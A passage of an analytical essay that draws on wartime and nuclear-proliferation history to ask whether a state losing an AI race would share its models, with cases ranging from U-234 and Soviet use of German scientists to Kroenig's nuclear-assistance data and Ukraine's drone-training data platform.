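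The Finnish front held in July. Ryti resigned on 1 August, and his successor, Marshal Mannerheim, told the Germans that the promise had bound only Ryti. Finland broke off relations with Germany on 2 September and stopped fighting the Soviet Union two days later. In return for its help, Germany had kept Finland in the war for about ten weeks.

The German weapons may even have made it easier for Finland to leave the war, since it could negotiate while its army was still holding the front. A losing state that shares AI to prevent a separate peace could likewise make it easier for its ally to leave, if the AI works well enough to make the ally safe. But Germany was sending Finland finished weapons that its own soldiers already used in large numbers, so we can infer little from this case about whether it would have shared its most secret technology to keep Finland in the war.

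### What did Germany hope to gain?

German officials wrote mostly about keeping Japan in the war and making it fight harder. Hitler wanted Japan to attack Singapore in 1941 and to wage more submarine warfare in 1943. Kowner argues that Germany took Japan's requests more seriously as it lost hope of defeating the Soviet Union. Dülffer writes in *German Strategy in the Tripartite Pact during the Second World War* that Germany and Japan fought basically separate wars and began even rudimentary naval cooperation only when it was evident that they would lose.

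Germany also wanted raw materials, especially rubber and tungsten, even after the return trade had almost collapsed. In 1944 and 1945 submarines left Asia with 2,606 tons of materials for Europe, but only 611 tons arrived. Germany was still trying to get tungsten and tin home in late 1944, so it offered that year's generous terms partly in exchange for goods it hoped to receive.

Neither motive explains U-234 very well. Germany would almost certainly have surrendered before the submarine could reach Japan, so it could not have gained from a longer Japanese resistance or received anything in return. Some of those involved may still have wanted Japan to fight on. Others may have been completing an order, since Japan had already paid for the uranium oxide. Kessler may also have been glad to leave, because Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, disliked him and he was rumoured to have been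 involved in plots against Hitler. None of the surviving explanations includes revenge or a wish to deny the victors a monopoly.

Despite its late generosity, Germany did not tell Japan everything. The Germans learned that the Allies had broken Japanese codes but did not inform Japan, according to a summary of *Reluctant Allies*, a 2002 book about German-Japanese relations, by the Centre for Maritime Historical Studies at the University of Exeter. The blockade cannot explain this, since a warning would have needed no cargo space. Germany may have doubted that Japan would keep the source secret, or feared that the news would make Japan less willing to share information. Either reason would fit the distrust that had slowed the exchange since 1941.

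## Where do weapons and experts go after a defeat?

Some of U-234's passengers ended up working for the United States instead of Japan. Weapons experts often outlive the government that employed them, and they still need an income. Much of a defeated state's technology therefore moves after the fighting stops, and often its government cannot control where it goes.

### Germany rebuilds in the Soviet Union

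The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned the country from making aircraft, armoured vehicles, heavy artillery, submarines or chemical weapons. Allied inspectors oversaw the dismantling of its arms factories. General Hans von Seeckt, who soon headed the army, wanted to keep German specialists employed and develop new weapons anyway. Soviet Russia had space beyond the inspectors' reach, and a civil war had ruined its own arms industry.

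According to Johnson's *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration*, the first contacts went through Karl Radek, a senior Bolshevik whom the Germans had arrested in 1919 for aiding revolutionaries. Radek met Seeckt while under house arrest in Berlin. In 1921 the German army set up a secret office to help German companies win Soviet contracts. From 1922 the army also put its own money into an aircraft plant outside Moscow and a chemical weapons complex near Samara.

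Three joint bases followed. In 1925 the Germans leased an airfield at Lipetsk, where they trained pilots and tested prototypes from most of Germany's remaining aircraft makers. In exchange, the Soviet air force could study all the technology there and train its own men alongside the Germans. From 1926 the two sides tested ways of spraying poison gas from aircraft, at first on the edge of Moscow. Some runs were inaccurate, so they moved the tests to a more remote site code-named Tomka. At Kama, a tank school, more than 200 Soviet and German students learned to drive, command and maintain armoured vehicles while German companies worked on new designs.

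The Soviet Union took most of a decade to benefit on a large scale. Its tank production rose from 26 in 1928 to 3,121 in 1932, which Johnson attributes partly to German help. The Red Army's head of mechanisation reported that Soviet tanks had gained a Krupp suspension, welding methods and gun sights from Kama. By the eve of the Second World War, most Soviet tank and chemical weapons production depended on factories that German firms had built, managed or equipped. Engineers could bring designs and experience with them, but the factories also needed German machine tools and capital.

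Germany gained trained officers, tested prototypes and a three-man tank turret copied from the Soviet T-28. Johnson argues in the University of Notre Dame's *Historian offers first deep dive into secret German-Soviet alliance* that Germany could not have started the war without this secret work. His claim is hard to test because nobody knows how fast Hitler could have rearmed from scratch. Hitler closed most of the bases after one more season in 1933. When he invaded the Soviet Union eight years later, his army faced the T-34, a tank whose design drew partly on work at Kama.

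The German army made most of the early decisions, with only sporadic oversight from the civilian government, and tried to hide its activities from ministers. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* revealed that German-funded plants in Russia were shipping munitions to the German army, and the German government fell. The Allies still withdrew their inspectors a month later, at Britain's request. After a pause, Foreign Minister Gustav Stresemann approved further cooperation, so from then on the transfer clearly had the government's consent.

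Germany had formally accepted disarmament, but its army then traded technical knowledge for a place to evade the restrictions. A victor that banned a defeated country from training large AI models could create a similar incentive. The country's researchers could offer their skills to a state that had chips and electricity but few people who knew how to use them.

### The race for German specialists

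In 1945 the victors occupied all of Germany, leaving no German government to negotiate. Some specialists chose which victor to surrender to. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Our German Scientists* (2016) describes how Magnus von Braun cycled up to an American sentry near the Austrian border and said that his brother Wernher, the inventor of the V-2 rocket, wanted to surrender. Wernher von Braun and his colleagues preferred the Americans to the Soviets, and the United States was eager to recruit them. In July its military chiefs combined several efforts to collect German specialists into Project Overcast, which became Project Paperclip in March 1946, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Paperclip*. In America, von Braun's team developed the Redstone, a large missile that first flew in 1953.

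The Soviet Union searched just as hard for Germany's atomic technology and scientists. In March 1945 Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, proposed sending teams to find them. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov 2000) cites an estimate that close to 40 Soviet atomic scientists went, although the country's only atomic laboratory had fewer than 100 staff. At the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute of Physics in Berlin, the Germans had already moved most of the equipment south. But the deputy director had never received the expected order to destroy the archives, so the Soviets found a complete description of the German uranium project. A losing government that plans to delete its AI models at the last minute could likewise fail if the order never arrives.

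By 15 May 1945, about a week after Germany's surrender, Beria was ordering German equipment moved to a Soviet laboratory, according to The Moscow Times' *German Role in Developing Soviet Nuclear Program Revealed in Newly Released Documents* (2025). The CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1957) explains that some German scientists went to the Soviet Union voluntarily, while the Soviets coerced others into five-year contracts.

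One German group, under the chemist Nikolaus Riehl, had to produce pure uranium metal at Elektrostal, near Moscow. About a dozen of its members knew the German wartime research, and the Soviets supplied the group with much of Germany's uranium stockpile. The group first tried using uranium oxide and calcium, but the metal was never pure enough. Uranium tetrafluoride worked better, and by mid-1946 the plant was making a ton of metal a month. The CIA estimated that the group had probably sped up this part of the Soviet programme by 6 to 12 months. Oleynikov concludes that the Soviets did not need the Germans to build a bomb but got it sooner with their help.

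The Soviets rewarded the Germans with prizes and bonuses, including more than 250,000 roubles for Riehl, according to the CIA, but told them little about the rest of the programme. All-Soviet teams worked on the same problems and received the Germans' data but seldom, if ever, shared their own. The Germans lived under constant guard and apparently had no direct part in designing weapons. By 1952 most of them were at Sukhumi, where the Soviets took them off secret work that year for a "cooling off" period of about two and a half years. Most of the scientists went home in 1955. Britain and the United States ran a programme called Dragon to identify the Germans in the Soviet project and find out when they would return, according to the National Security Archive. The Americans were more willing to let foreign experts stay. *Physicists as reparations*, in Physics Today, shows European scientists,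 at least one of them German, swearing allegiance to the United States in 1952.

Von Gersdorff (2004), in *Transfer of German Aeronautical Knowledge After 1945*, describes how aeronautical research in Germany stopped after the war and many engineers went abroad, although many later returned. The Allies had first pick of the specialists, and others later went to less-developed countries that wanted to modernise, according to Logan's summary of work by the historian Michael Neufeld. The aircraft designer Kurt Tank moved to Argentina and built a jet fighter that flew in 1950 but never entered mass production, then designed another for India. In the early 1960s German engineers worked on rockets for Egypt, but the rockets never flew accurately. Most of the engineers left within a few years, after Israel threatened them and West Germany offered them jobs to bring them home.

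Argentina and Egypt gained much less from hiring foreign experts than the superpowers did, even though the experts had similar training. A few experts could design a prototype, but these countries lacked the industry to turn it into a reliable weapon.

### Iraq parks its aircraft in Iran

When a US-led coalition started bombing Iraq in January 1991 to force its army out of Kuwait, Iraq had more than 700 combat aircraft. Many were in concrete shelters, but these did not withstand the coalition's bombs. Saddam Hussein sent many of his best aircraft to Iran, which he had fought from 1980 to 1988. Jordan was friendly, but aircraft flying there would probably have met coalition fighters on the way.

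Captured Iraqi records show that Saddam ordered the pilots to fly to Iran, according to Brill in *Remembering Desert Storm and the Gulf War(s) Odyssey of Iraq’s Air Force*. Observers had at first taken the pilots for defectors. Saddam wrote to his commanders that the aircraft were in Iran for safekeeping until it was time to use them against the enemy.

Iran had agreed before the war to shelter Iraqi civilian and transport aircraft. Brill finds no evidence that the agreement covered warplanes, and Iran's president wrote in his memoirs that the first warplanes arrived without permission. In *What Happened to the Iraqi Air Force?*, Haulman (2015) writes instead that Iraq persuaded Iran to take its combat aircraft, but without a guarantee that Iran would return them. Either way, Saddam was relying on the goodwill of a recent enemy that still held many of his soldiers prisoner.

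Iraq announced that 115 of its warplanes were in Iran, but Haulman counts 121, about a sixth of the combat fleet. By April 1991 Iranian crews were painting their own insignia on some of them. Iran later justified keeping the planes by citing the damage Iraq had done in the 1980s, and told Iraq that UN sanctions prevented their return. Before the US invasion of 2003, Saddam complained that the Iranians were "even stronger than before; they now have our air force."

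It is less clear how much Iran gained. In March 1992 an Iraqi military attaché reported that Russian and North Korean technicians had helped maintain 91 Soviet-made aircraft, of which 85 were operational, and that Syrians were helping to train Iranian pilots. If he was right, Iran needed only about a year and some foreign help to get most of them flying. But in 1998 an American analyst doubted that the Iranians could even start the engines, and Iran denied having used the warplanes. Some remained useful, because Iran sent aircraft back to Iraq in 2014 to fight the Islamic State, as Brill reports in the second part of the article. But Haulman, writing a year later, says none ever returned.

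Iran kept the Iraqi aircraft. It questioned the pilots about the Iranian targets they had attacked in the Iran-Iraq War, then let them go home, except for a few who defected. Gunmen killed many former pilots after 2003, and Brill suspects that Iran's interrogations helped the killers find them.

Saddam had agreed to let Iran store his aircraft, not keep them, so this was at most a partial transfer. A government that stores an AI model on foreign servers could be making the same mistake. Unlike Saddam, who lost his aircraft, it would still have its own copy. But the host could use the model without anyone noticing, whereas Iran had to repaint the aircraft publicly.

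### Unpaid scientists after the Soviet collapse

The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 without an invasion, after decades of an arms race it could not afford. Its scientists may therefore be a better guide than the German scientists of 1945 to what would happen to experts in a country that lost an AI race. State funding for science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, and thousands of scientists and technicians emigrated or changed careers.

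Some buyers approached Russian scientists directly. Two interviewees cited in Schweitzer's *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) knew half a dozen colleagues who had travelled to Iran. Other scientists had made contracts with Iranian institutions. Salary offers were about $5,000 a month, and one microbiologist said he had been bluntly asked to resume developing biological weapons, though not for Russia.

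The United States tried to remove the incentive to sell. In late 1991 Congress let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons under the Nunn-Lugar programme, and it later added much more. Most of the money went on weapons rather than people. With this help, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their nuclear warheads to Russia by the end of 1996. Western governments also helped set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow and a similar centre in Kyiv, which paid former weapons researchers to do civilian work. The Moscow centre spent hundreds of millions of dollars, and tens of thousands of scientists took part in its projects.

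Ball and Gerber surveyed about 600 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, to find out whether Western grants kept scientists from working for hostile states. About 21% said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea, according to the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture by Ball, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*. The share was 12% among scientists with Western grants and 25% among those without. (Half the sample had grants, so these shares imply 18.5% overall, not 21%, and at least one of the three figures is probably an adjusted estimate.) Scientists who had done weapons research were as willing to go as the others. Russian grants did not reduce willingness, according to a 2005 conference paper on the survey, also titled *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*.

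Ball concluded that the programmes work, but the survey is weaker evidence than that suggests. Scientists who win Western grants may already have better contacts in the West and less reason to look elsewhere. Comparing them only with rejected applicants would partly fix this, but the 25% also includes people who never applied. Those most eager to leave may have gone in the 1990s, before the survey. The nuclear ministry barred the researchers from its institutes, so the survey missed many of the people who knew most about building a bomb. The State Department's programme for the Moscow centre also paid for the survey, which was meant to evaluate that kind of support.

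Saying that one would consider a job in North Korea is also very different from taking it. Schweitzer's interviews suggest that some scientists did work for Iran. The programmes probably helped, but how much is unknown because nobody can count the scientists who would have gone without the grants. The programmes also depended on Russia's cooperation. Schweitzer's *Containing Russia's Nuclear Firebirds* reproduces a decree by President Dmitry Medvedev from August 2010 and the diplomatic note on Russia's withdrawal from the Moscow centre.

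### If the government says no

A government can decide not to share its AI and still fail to keep it in the country. Riehl and von Braun did not need Germany's permission to work for its enemies, and Iran's recruiters could approach Russian scientists without going through Moscow. It is still disputed whether Pakistani officials consented to the Khan network's sales of nuclear technology abroad.

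AI would be easier to carry than most of what these people knew. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. If a researcher took the drive abroad against orders, that would be a leak rather than a transfer, but the recipient would have the same model. Researchers could also leave with only their tacit knowledge of how to train the next model.

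The chance that a losing state's AI spreads is therefore higher than the chance that the state chooses to share it. The difference is probably small while the state still pays and guards its researchers, and much larger once it collapses. Where the researchers go would then depend mostly on who offers them work. They would have more options than Soviet bomb designers did, because ordinary companies in many countries would hire them. Few would need to consider working for North Korea unless the victor barred them from their profession or other countries refused them visas.

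Anyone hiring a defeated state's AI researchers to learn its secrets would have to move quickly. The Soviets kept German scientists away from classified work for two and a half years before letting them go home, and AI methods would probably be out of date sooner than that. The researchers' ability to develop new methods would last longer, so a government that wanted to keep its AI to itself would also have to give them a reason to stay.

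## What does the spread of nuclear technology show?

The cases so far involve a handful of governments in very different wars, so it is hard to tell what led them to share. The record on nuclear technology is more systematic, covering half a century and including many states that could have shared but did not. Nuclear technology could also later threaten the supplier's own survival, as advanced AI might.

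Much of the evidence comes from Kroenig's work on sensitive nuclear assistance. He uses the term for state-sponsored help with designing or building nuclear weapons, transfers of significant amounts of weapons-grade material, or help with plants that can make such material by enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel.

### Why strong states share less

Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, starts from the idea that the spread of nuclear weapons harms powerful states more than weak ones, where a powerful state is one able to fight a ground war on the other state's territory. Kroenig (2010) used Iran as an example in a talk about his book of the same title. The United States could invade Iran, but if Iran had nuclear weapons, an invasion would be far more dangerous and American threats of force would be less credible. A regional crisis could draw in American troops.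 Allies with their own nuclear weapons would also need American protection less. A state that could never have invaded Iran does not have these advantages to lose.

Kroenig derives three predictions from this. A state is less likely to help a country it could otherwise invade, because this would limit its own freedom to act. It is more likely to help a country it shares an enemy with, because the new bomb will constrain that enemy. And it is less likely to help anyone if it relies on a superpower for protection. Superpowers can send forces anywhere, so they oppose the spread of nuclear weapons everywhere and pressure the states that depend on them.

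Only one of these conditions, a shared enemy, gives a government a reason to share. The other two concern what might stop it from sharing, so a state could meet both and still have no interest in helping anyone.

### Fourteen pairs in fifty years

Kroenig tested the predictions on data from 1951 to 2000. The potential suppliers were nuclear-armed states and those that had mastered parts of the process for making nuclear fuel, according to IGERT's *Understanding Why Nuclear States Provide Sensitive Nuclear Assistance*, a summary by the American research programme that trained him. The potential recipients were all states without nuclear weapons. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, a companion article, lists the transfers that at least two sources confirmed:

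| Supplier | Recipients, with the approximate year help began |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union | China (1958) |
| France | Israel (1959), Japan (1971), Pakistan (1974), Taiwan (1975), Egypt (1980) |
| Italy | Iraq (1976) |
| West Germany | Brazil (1979) |
| China | Pakistan (1981), Iran (1984), Algeria (1986) |
| Pakistan | Iran (1987), Libya (1997), North Korea (1997) |

In any given year, almost no pairs of states have a transfer between them. Kroenig therefore uses a form of logistic regression that the political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng developed for rare events. Logistic regression estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome, but the ordinary version tends to underestimate the probability of such events.

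Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008) reports results that supported all three predictions. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bans the spread of nuclear weapons, were also less likely to supply help. Economic motives seemed to matter little. According to IGERT, states sometimes share for economic gain, but not when this would undermine their own security.

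This method has the advantage over case studies of counting the states that did not share. But the data do not distinguish a state that refused a request from one that nobody asked. Egypt sought help from the Soviet Union and then from China, starting in the 1960s, and both refused. Kroenig uses Egypt as an example of a country that could not find a supplier, yet the table lists it as a recipient of French help in 1980. He presumably considers the French help too small to matter, but a yes-or-no variable cannot show how much help a state received.

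France, China and Pakistan account for 11 of the 14 pairs, so the statistics mostly describe the behaviour of three governments. Largely the same officials and companies may have been involved in several of France's five transfers, so these cannot be treated as independent cases.

### How much did the help matter?

*Importing the Bomb* tests whether countries that received sensitive nuclear help were more likely to get nuclear weapons. It uses a Cox model, which estimates how a factor multiplies the chance that a country without the bomb will acquire it in a given year. That chance was about 8.1 times as high with sensitive help as without it, an increase of 711% (coefficient 2.093, standard error 0.641), though the true multiple could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 28. Among countries already running a weapons programme, the increase was 338%. Kroenig also compared recipients with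 otherwise similar countries that got no help, and again found a large effect.

These percentages measure what recipients gained, not how strongly a shared enemy affects a supplier's decision. They also rest on very few cases. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, and only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive help. The other nine of the twelve recipients still had no bomb in 2000. The result remains statistically significant if China, Israel or Pakistan is left out, but not if any two of them are. Kroenig finds this unsurprising, because only one country would then have had help and built a bomb.

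### Was it really not about money?

Kroenig argues that suppliers of nuclear technology often charged little or nothing for it. The Soviet Union, for example, "loaned" China the main parts for its enrichment and reprocessing plants. He makes this point against the common assumption that poor or isolated states sell nuclear technology because they need cash.

Wellerstein (2012), a historian who reviewed the book, objects that Kroenig treats each state as a single decision-maker. A sum too small to affect Pakistan's economy could still tempt the people who arranged the sale. Kroenig defends the theory as "probabilistic", meaning it identifies what makes sharing more likely and allows for exceptions. Wellerstein finds it hard to see what this means in practice. Kroenig's defence is fair for a statistical claim, but with only 14 pairs, even two or three exceptions matter.

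George Michael's review of *Exporting the Bomb* in Strategic Studies Quarterly gives North Korea's help to Syria as an example of a transfer for money. The statistical test that found little role for commerce could not include this case, which is one of the best candidates for a purely commercial deal. North Korea may have helped Syria build a reactor between 2001 and 2007, but the data end in 2000, and Kroenig does not count reactors as sensitive.

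Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, explains the spread of nuclear technology mainly by competition between sellers. The study traced the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. Suppliers want market share, so buyers can play them off against each other for lower prices and looser rules on using the technology. The great powers can stop this by forming a cartel, but this is harder when their rivalry is intense. In 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union began to set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricted the sale of enrichment and reprocessing plants. Seven of the ten states that have ever acquired nuclear weapons did so by 1974, two more by 1990, and only North Korea after that.

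The timing fits, but the seven early states include the United States, which built its bomb before there was a nuclear market. India's test in 1974 also alarmed many governments, so they might have become more careful even without a cartel. Gheorghe accepts that security affects what suppliers do but argues that they put market share first because they need it to pursue any other goal.

Commercial motives explain some of the transfers better than Kroenig's theory does. Italy and West Germany both relied on American protection, which should have made them cautious, and Italy had no obvious enemy in common with Iraq in 1976. France helped Israel against Egypt and later helped Egypt too. The two theories can be combined if sellers look for customers mainly among countries that cannot threaten them.

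### Ordinary nuclear aid

In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied peaceful nuclear assistance, using more than 2,000 agreements between pairs of states from 1950 to 2000. He found that governments gave it to strengthen their allies and to get closer to their enemies' enemies, and that democracies also gave it to support other democracies. The much larger number of cases makes it more credible that shared enemies matter, although agreeing to cooperate on a power station is a far smaller step than handing over a bomb design.

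Fuhrmann also questions whether peaceful help is as harmless as Kroenig's definition implies. Fuhrmann's dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, argues that such help gives a country trained scientists and a nuclear bureaucracy, which make it more willing to start a weapons programme. Kroenig tested a similar claim and found that countries that had received help building a reactor were, if anything, less likely to get the bomb. He suggests that some countries may have given up nuclear weapons in return for civilian technology, as the NPT intended. The two results are not directly comparable because Kroenig recorded only whether a country had ever had help with a reactor, while Fuhrmann counted cooperation agreements. If Fuhrmann is right, a state could spread a dangerous capability just by training another country's engineers.

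### France helps Israel after Suez

In 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal. Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt, but American pressure, mainly on Britain, forced them to stop. The failure showed how little France could do on its own in the Middle East. Nasser was also helping the rebels fighting French rule in Algeria.

French and Israeli officials had discussed a small reactor before the attack. In 1957 France agreed to build a much larger one at Dimona in the Negev desert. According to Kroenig, France also built a plant there to extract plutonium, gave Israel a weapon design, trained Israeli scientists and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. Kroenig dates the sensitive help to 1959–65. Israel had probably assembled its first weapon by 1967.

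Wellerstein thinks France's nuclear aid to Israel fits Kroenig's theory best, partly because historians can read the French archives. France shared an enemy with Israel, was willing to defy Washington and could not have invaded Israel. Of the 14 pairs, this is also the closest to a transfer by a losing side, because France was losing the war in Algeria, which became independent in 1962.

But nobody was threatening France itself, and it tested its own bomb in 1960. It also kept helping Israel for about three years after leaving Algeria, when it had much less reason to fear Nasser. President Charles de Gaulle had tried to end the government's role in 1960, but a compromise let French companies finish the work they had started. The defeats probably explain why France agreed to help, but not why the help continued for so long. Contracts and personal ties may have mattered more by then.

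### The Soviet Union helps China, then stops

The Soviet Union was not losing when it helped China's nuclear program. From 1958 to 1960 it supplied parts for an enrichment plant at Lanzhou and a reprocessing plant at Jiuquan, and trained Chinese technicians. It had launched the first satellite in 1957 and seemed to be catching up with the United States. According to Kroenig's first prediction, it should have been unwilling to help, because it shared a long border with China and could have invaded it. Kroenig explains the transfer by their common enemy, the United States. In 1958 China shelled islands held by Taiwan, and Moscow feared that the United States would attack the Chinese mainland.

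In June 1959 the Soviet Union told China that it would not send the prototype bomb it had promised, and in the summer of 1960 it withdrew its experts. (Michael writes that China did receive a prototype, but Kroenig lists no weapon design among the Soviet transfers.) Soviet leaders had begun to see a nuclear-armed China as a danger to their position in Asia. By the late 1960s they were considering an attack on China's nuclear forces.

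The Soviet Union was able to stop helping China partway through because it was sending machines and people over several years. But China had already received enough to continue alone, and it tested a bomb in October 1964.

### Pakistan after its defeat

In December 1971 Pakistan lost a war against India. It also lost East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, where more than half its people lived. Within weeks its new leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, started a nuclear weapons programme. The defeat explains why Pakistan wanted the bomb, but Pakistan did not yet have any nuclear weapons technology to share.

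China, which also regarded India as an enemy, helped Pakistan from the early 1980s. Michael reports that it gave Pakistan blueprints for a weapon and 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. International inspectors assume that 25 kilograms is enough for a basic bomb, so this would have been enough for two. In return, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan gave China details he had taken from Europe of advanced centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium.

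Khan's network supplied Iran from 1987, and later Libya and North Korea. In 2004 he confessed on television to acting without the government's authority, but he later took this back. Kroenig calls the exports state-sponsored "according to any reasonable definition of the term", because heads of state and army chiefs actively supported them. Wellerstein agrees that much of the evidence points to very senior officials but doubts that there was a single national strategy. The exports still count as a transfer by the state if officials who could have stopped Khan knowingly let him continue.

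According to the strategic explanation, as Michael summarises it, Pakistan felt abandoned by the United States after the Soviet war in Afghanistan, resented the sanctions that followed its 1998 nuclear tests, and wanted to strengthen America's rivals. The dates only partly fit. In 1987 Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan, and Pakistan was still receiving large amounts of American aid. Help to Libya and North Korea began after the aid had stopped but before the 1998 sanctions. North Korea also had missile technology that Pakistan wanted, so that deal may have been a simple exchange.

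In January 1990, Pakistan's army chief, Mirza Aslam Beg, reportedly threatened that Pakistan might have to share nuclear technology with Iran if it lost US support. Henry Rowen, a senior US defence official at the time, later recalled the threat, but Beg denied making it. The United States suspended aid that October anyway, because the president could no longer certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device.

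If Rowen's account is right, Beg was threatening to start something that Khan's network had been doing for more than two years. American officials apparently did not know this, so they could have continued the aid in return for restraint that Pakistan was not showing. Any bargain that trades technology for restraint has this problem. Pakistan was not losing a war in 1990, but it was about to lose its most powerful supporter while its main enemy remained much stronger, which is close to the situation Kroenig warns about. Good Authority quotes his advice that policymakers should "beware of the end of security alliances", because a state without a protector does not have to worry about antagonising one.

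### Does losing itself raise the chance?

None of the 14 pairs in the most systematic study involves a supplier that faced defeat at home. The study also measures how strong a supplier was compared with the recipient, not whether the supplier was getting weaker. Its data begin in 1951, so they leave out the nuclear transfers that most resemble a losing state's decision. In 1940, France sent its heavy water to Britain, and British scientists told Americans about their work on a bomb.

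Kroenig's theory implies that a state whose army is collapsing has less to lose by arming others, because it can no longer invade them anyway. A state at war also shares an enemy with its allies, which gives it a reason to arm them. If it depends on a superpower and still hopes to be rescued, it has strong reason to obey that superpower's pressure not to share. That pressure has little effect if the superpower has given up on the state or is the enemy.

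Some changes over time fit this. Michael notes that China began to support non-proliferation as it grew stronger, while Russia became more willing to help countries such as Iran after its power declined. But China also joined the NPT in 1992 and wanted better relations with the United States, and Russia's main project in Iran was a civilian power station that earned it money.

The Soviet collapse of 1991 is evidence against a simple link between losing and sharing nuclear technology. No other nuclear power has lost so much since 1945, and the collapse left Russia short of money. Yet Russia is not among the suppliers on Kroenig's list, which runs to 2000. It may have held back because it still had a large nuclear arsenal and much to gain from good relations with the West. Russian scientists had fewer reasons to hold back, as their contacts with Iran showed.

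South Africa's white minority government expected to lose power. Before it did, around 1990, it dismantled its six finished nuclear bombs, and it did not give the technology to anyone. Its leaders said they no longer needed the bombs because the Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving Angola. Many observers suspect that they also did not want a black government to have them.

### From bombs to AI models

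The importance of shared enemies probably carries over best from nuclear weapons to AI. This pattern appears in both Kroenig's and Fuhrmann's data, and the reasoning behind it does not depend on the technology. A state losing to a stronger rival should prefer recipients that can cause that rival trouble.

The idea that weak states have little to fear from sharing a weapon is less convincing for AI. A nuclear weapon is useful mainly because it deters attacks. France could give one to Israel without much worry, because Israel had no reason to threaten France with it. An AI model can write software, break into networks and do commercial work, so a recipient could use it against the supplier's companies or government without a war, even if neither country could invade the other. But the same abilities make a model useful to many more countries, so a losing state would have more potential buyers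 than a seller of bomb designs.

That is also why Kroenig's result on economic motives may not hold for AI. Hardly anyone can legally buy a reprocessing plant, whereas millions of people and companies already pay to use AI. The market Gheorghe describes is closer to the AI market, especially since several Chinese developers offer models of similar quality. A losing state would achieve little by withholding its model if customers could get a comparable one elsewhere. The rivalry between the United States and China would also make it hard for them to form a cartel like the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

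Controls on nuclear technology depend heavily on physical material. Inspectors can account for uranium and plutonium by weight. Large plants take years to build, which gave the United States time to pressure its allies. Argentina planned to sell reprocessing technology to Libya in 1985 but dropped the deal after the US government objected. A state could, however, upload an AI model before any other government knew it was considering this.

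Bomb designs are the part of the nuclear record most like model weights, because a recipient can copy them. China gave one to Pakistan in the 1980s, and Khan's network later sold a Chinese design to Libya. Nuclear material was harder to pass on, and Libya never built a bomb. China and Pakistan had both received sensitive help before they became suppliers, and together they were the suppliers in six of the 14 pairs. China helped Pakistan more than twenty years after receiving Soviet help, but the recipient of an AI model could pass it on the same day.

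## What do states at war share today?

Most of the nuclear suppliers were at peace when they shared. The states at war today share drones, missiles and satellite launches. In March 2026 Ukraine also let its allies train AI software for drones on images from its war with Russia. This is probably the closest a state at war has come to sharing AI capabilities, although Ukraine offers data and not a frontier model.

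### What Ukraine is sharing

Ukraine has millions of hours of combat footage filmed from the air, according to Reuters' *Ukraine sees 'priceless' digital battlefield data trove as key to West's support* (2025). Software trained on such footage can recognise a tank or a soldier and keep a drone on course after jamming cuts its link to the pilot. *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) attributes most failed drone missions to the weakness of that link.

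Before software can learn from the footage, people have to label what each image shows. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026) that the Ukrainian platform, Avengers Labs, holds 5 million labelled frames, most of them from the army's DELTA combat system. The think tank CEPA quotes Ruslan Prylypko, a Ukrainian specialist in military information systems, on why the labels matter: a company that wants to intercept Shahed drones needs thousands of pictures of Shaheds from different angles and has no use for pictures of trenches. The images also have to be recent, because Russian crews weld cages and improvised armour onto their tanks, and a model trained on older pictures may not recognise the altered tanks.

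UNIAN's *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of a New York Times report, describes how developers train AI models on Ukraine's war videos. A developer chooses a type of target and the images that go with it. The model then trains on those images in a sandbox, an isolated computer system that doesn't give the developer direct access to them. The developer checks how often the model reports a target that isn't there and how often it misses a real one. If the results are good enough, the model can go straight into a drone's fire-control computer. Ukraine also anonymizes the data and delays their release to protect its soldiers, according to Livingstone (2026) in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*.

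A partner therefore keeps a model trained on the pictures, but not the pictures themselves. Ukraine can later close the platform to that partner, but it can't easily take back what the model has learned.

It is hard to say how good these models are. Ukraine's ministry claims that a detection system trained on the platform finds 70% of all targets in real time, as Rozouvan (2026) reports in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*. The ministry has a reason to promote the system, and the figure doesn't account for false alarms. But three products developed on the platform are already in use at the front, according to LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026).

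### What Kyiv wants in return

Ukraine charges its partners nothing for the data, but UNIAN reports that companies must give the Ukrainian army a licence for any software they develop with it. Britain made a similar calculation in 1940, when it sent the Tizard Mission to offer wartime knowledge to America, which had more industry. Unlike Britain, which handed over the magnetron itself, Ukraine keeps the archive. The licences are useful only once the software is finished, so they would do little for a state that expected defeat within weeks.

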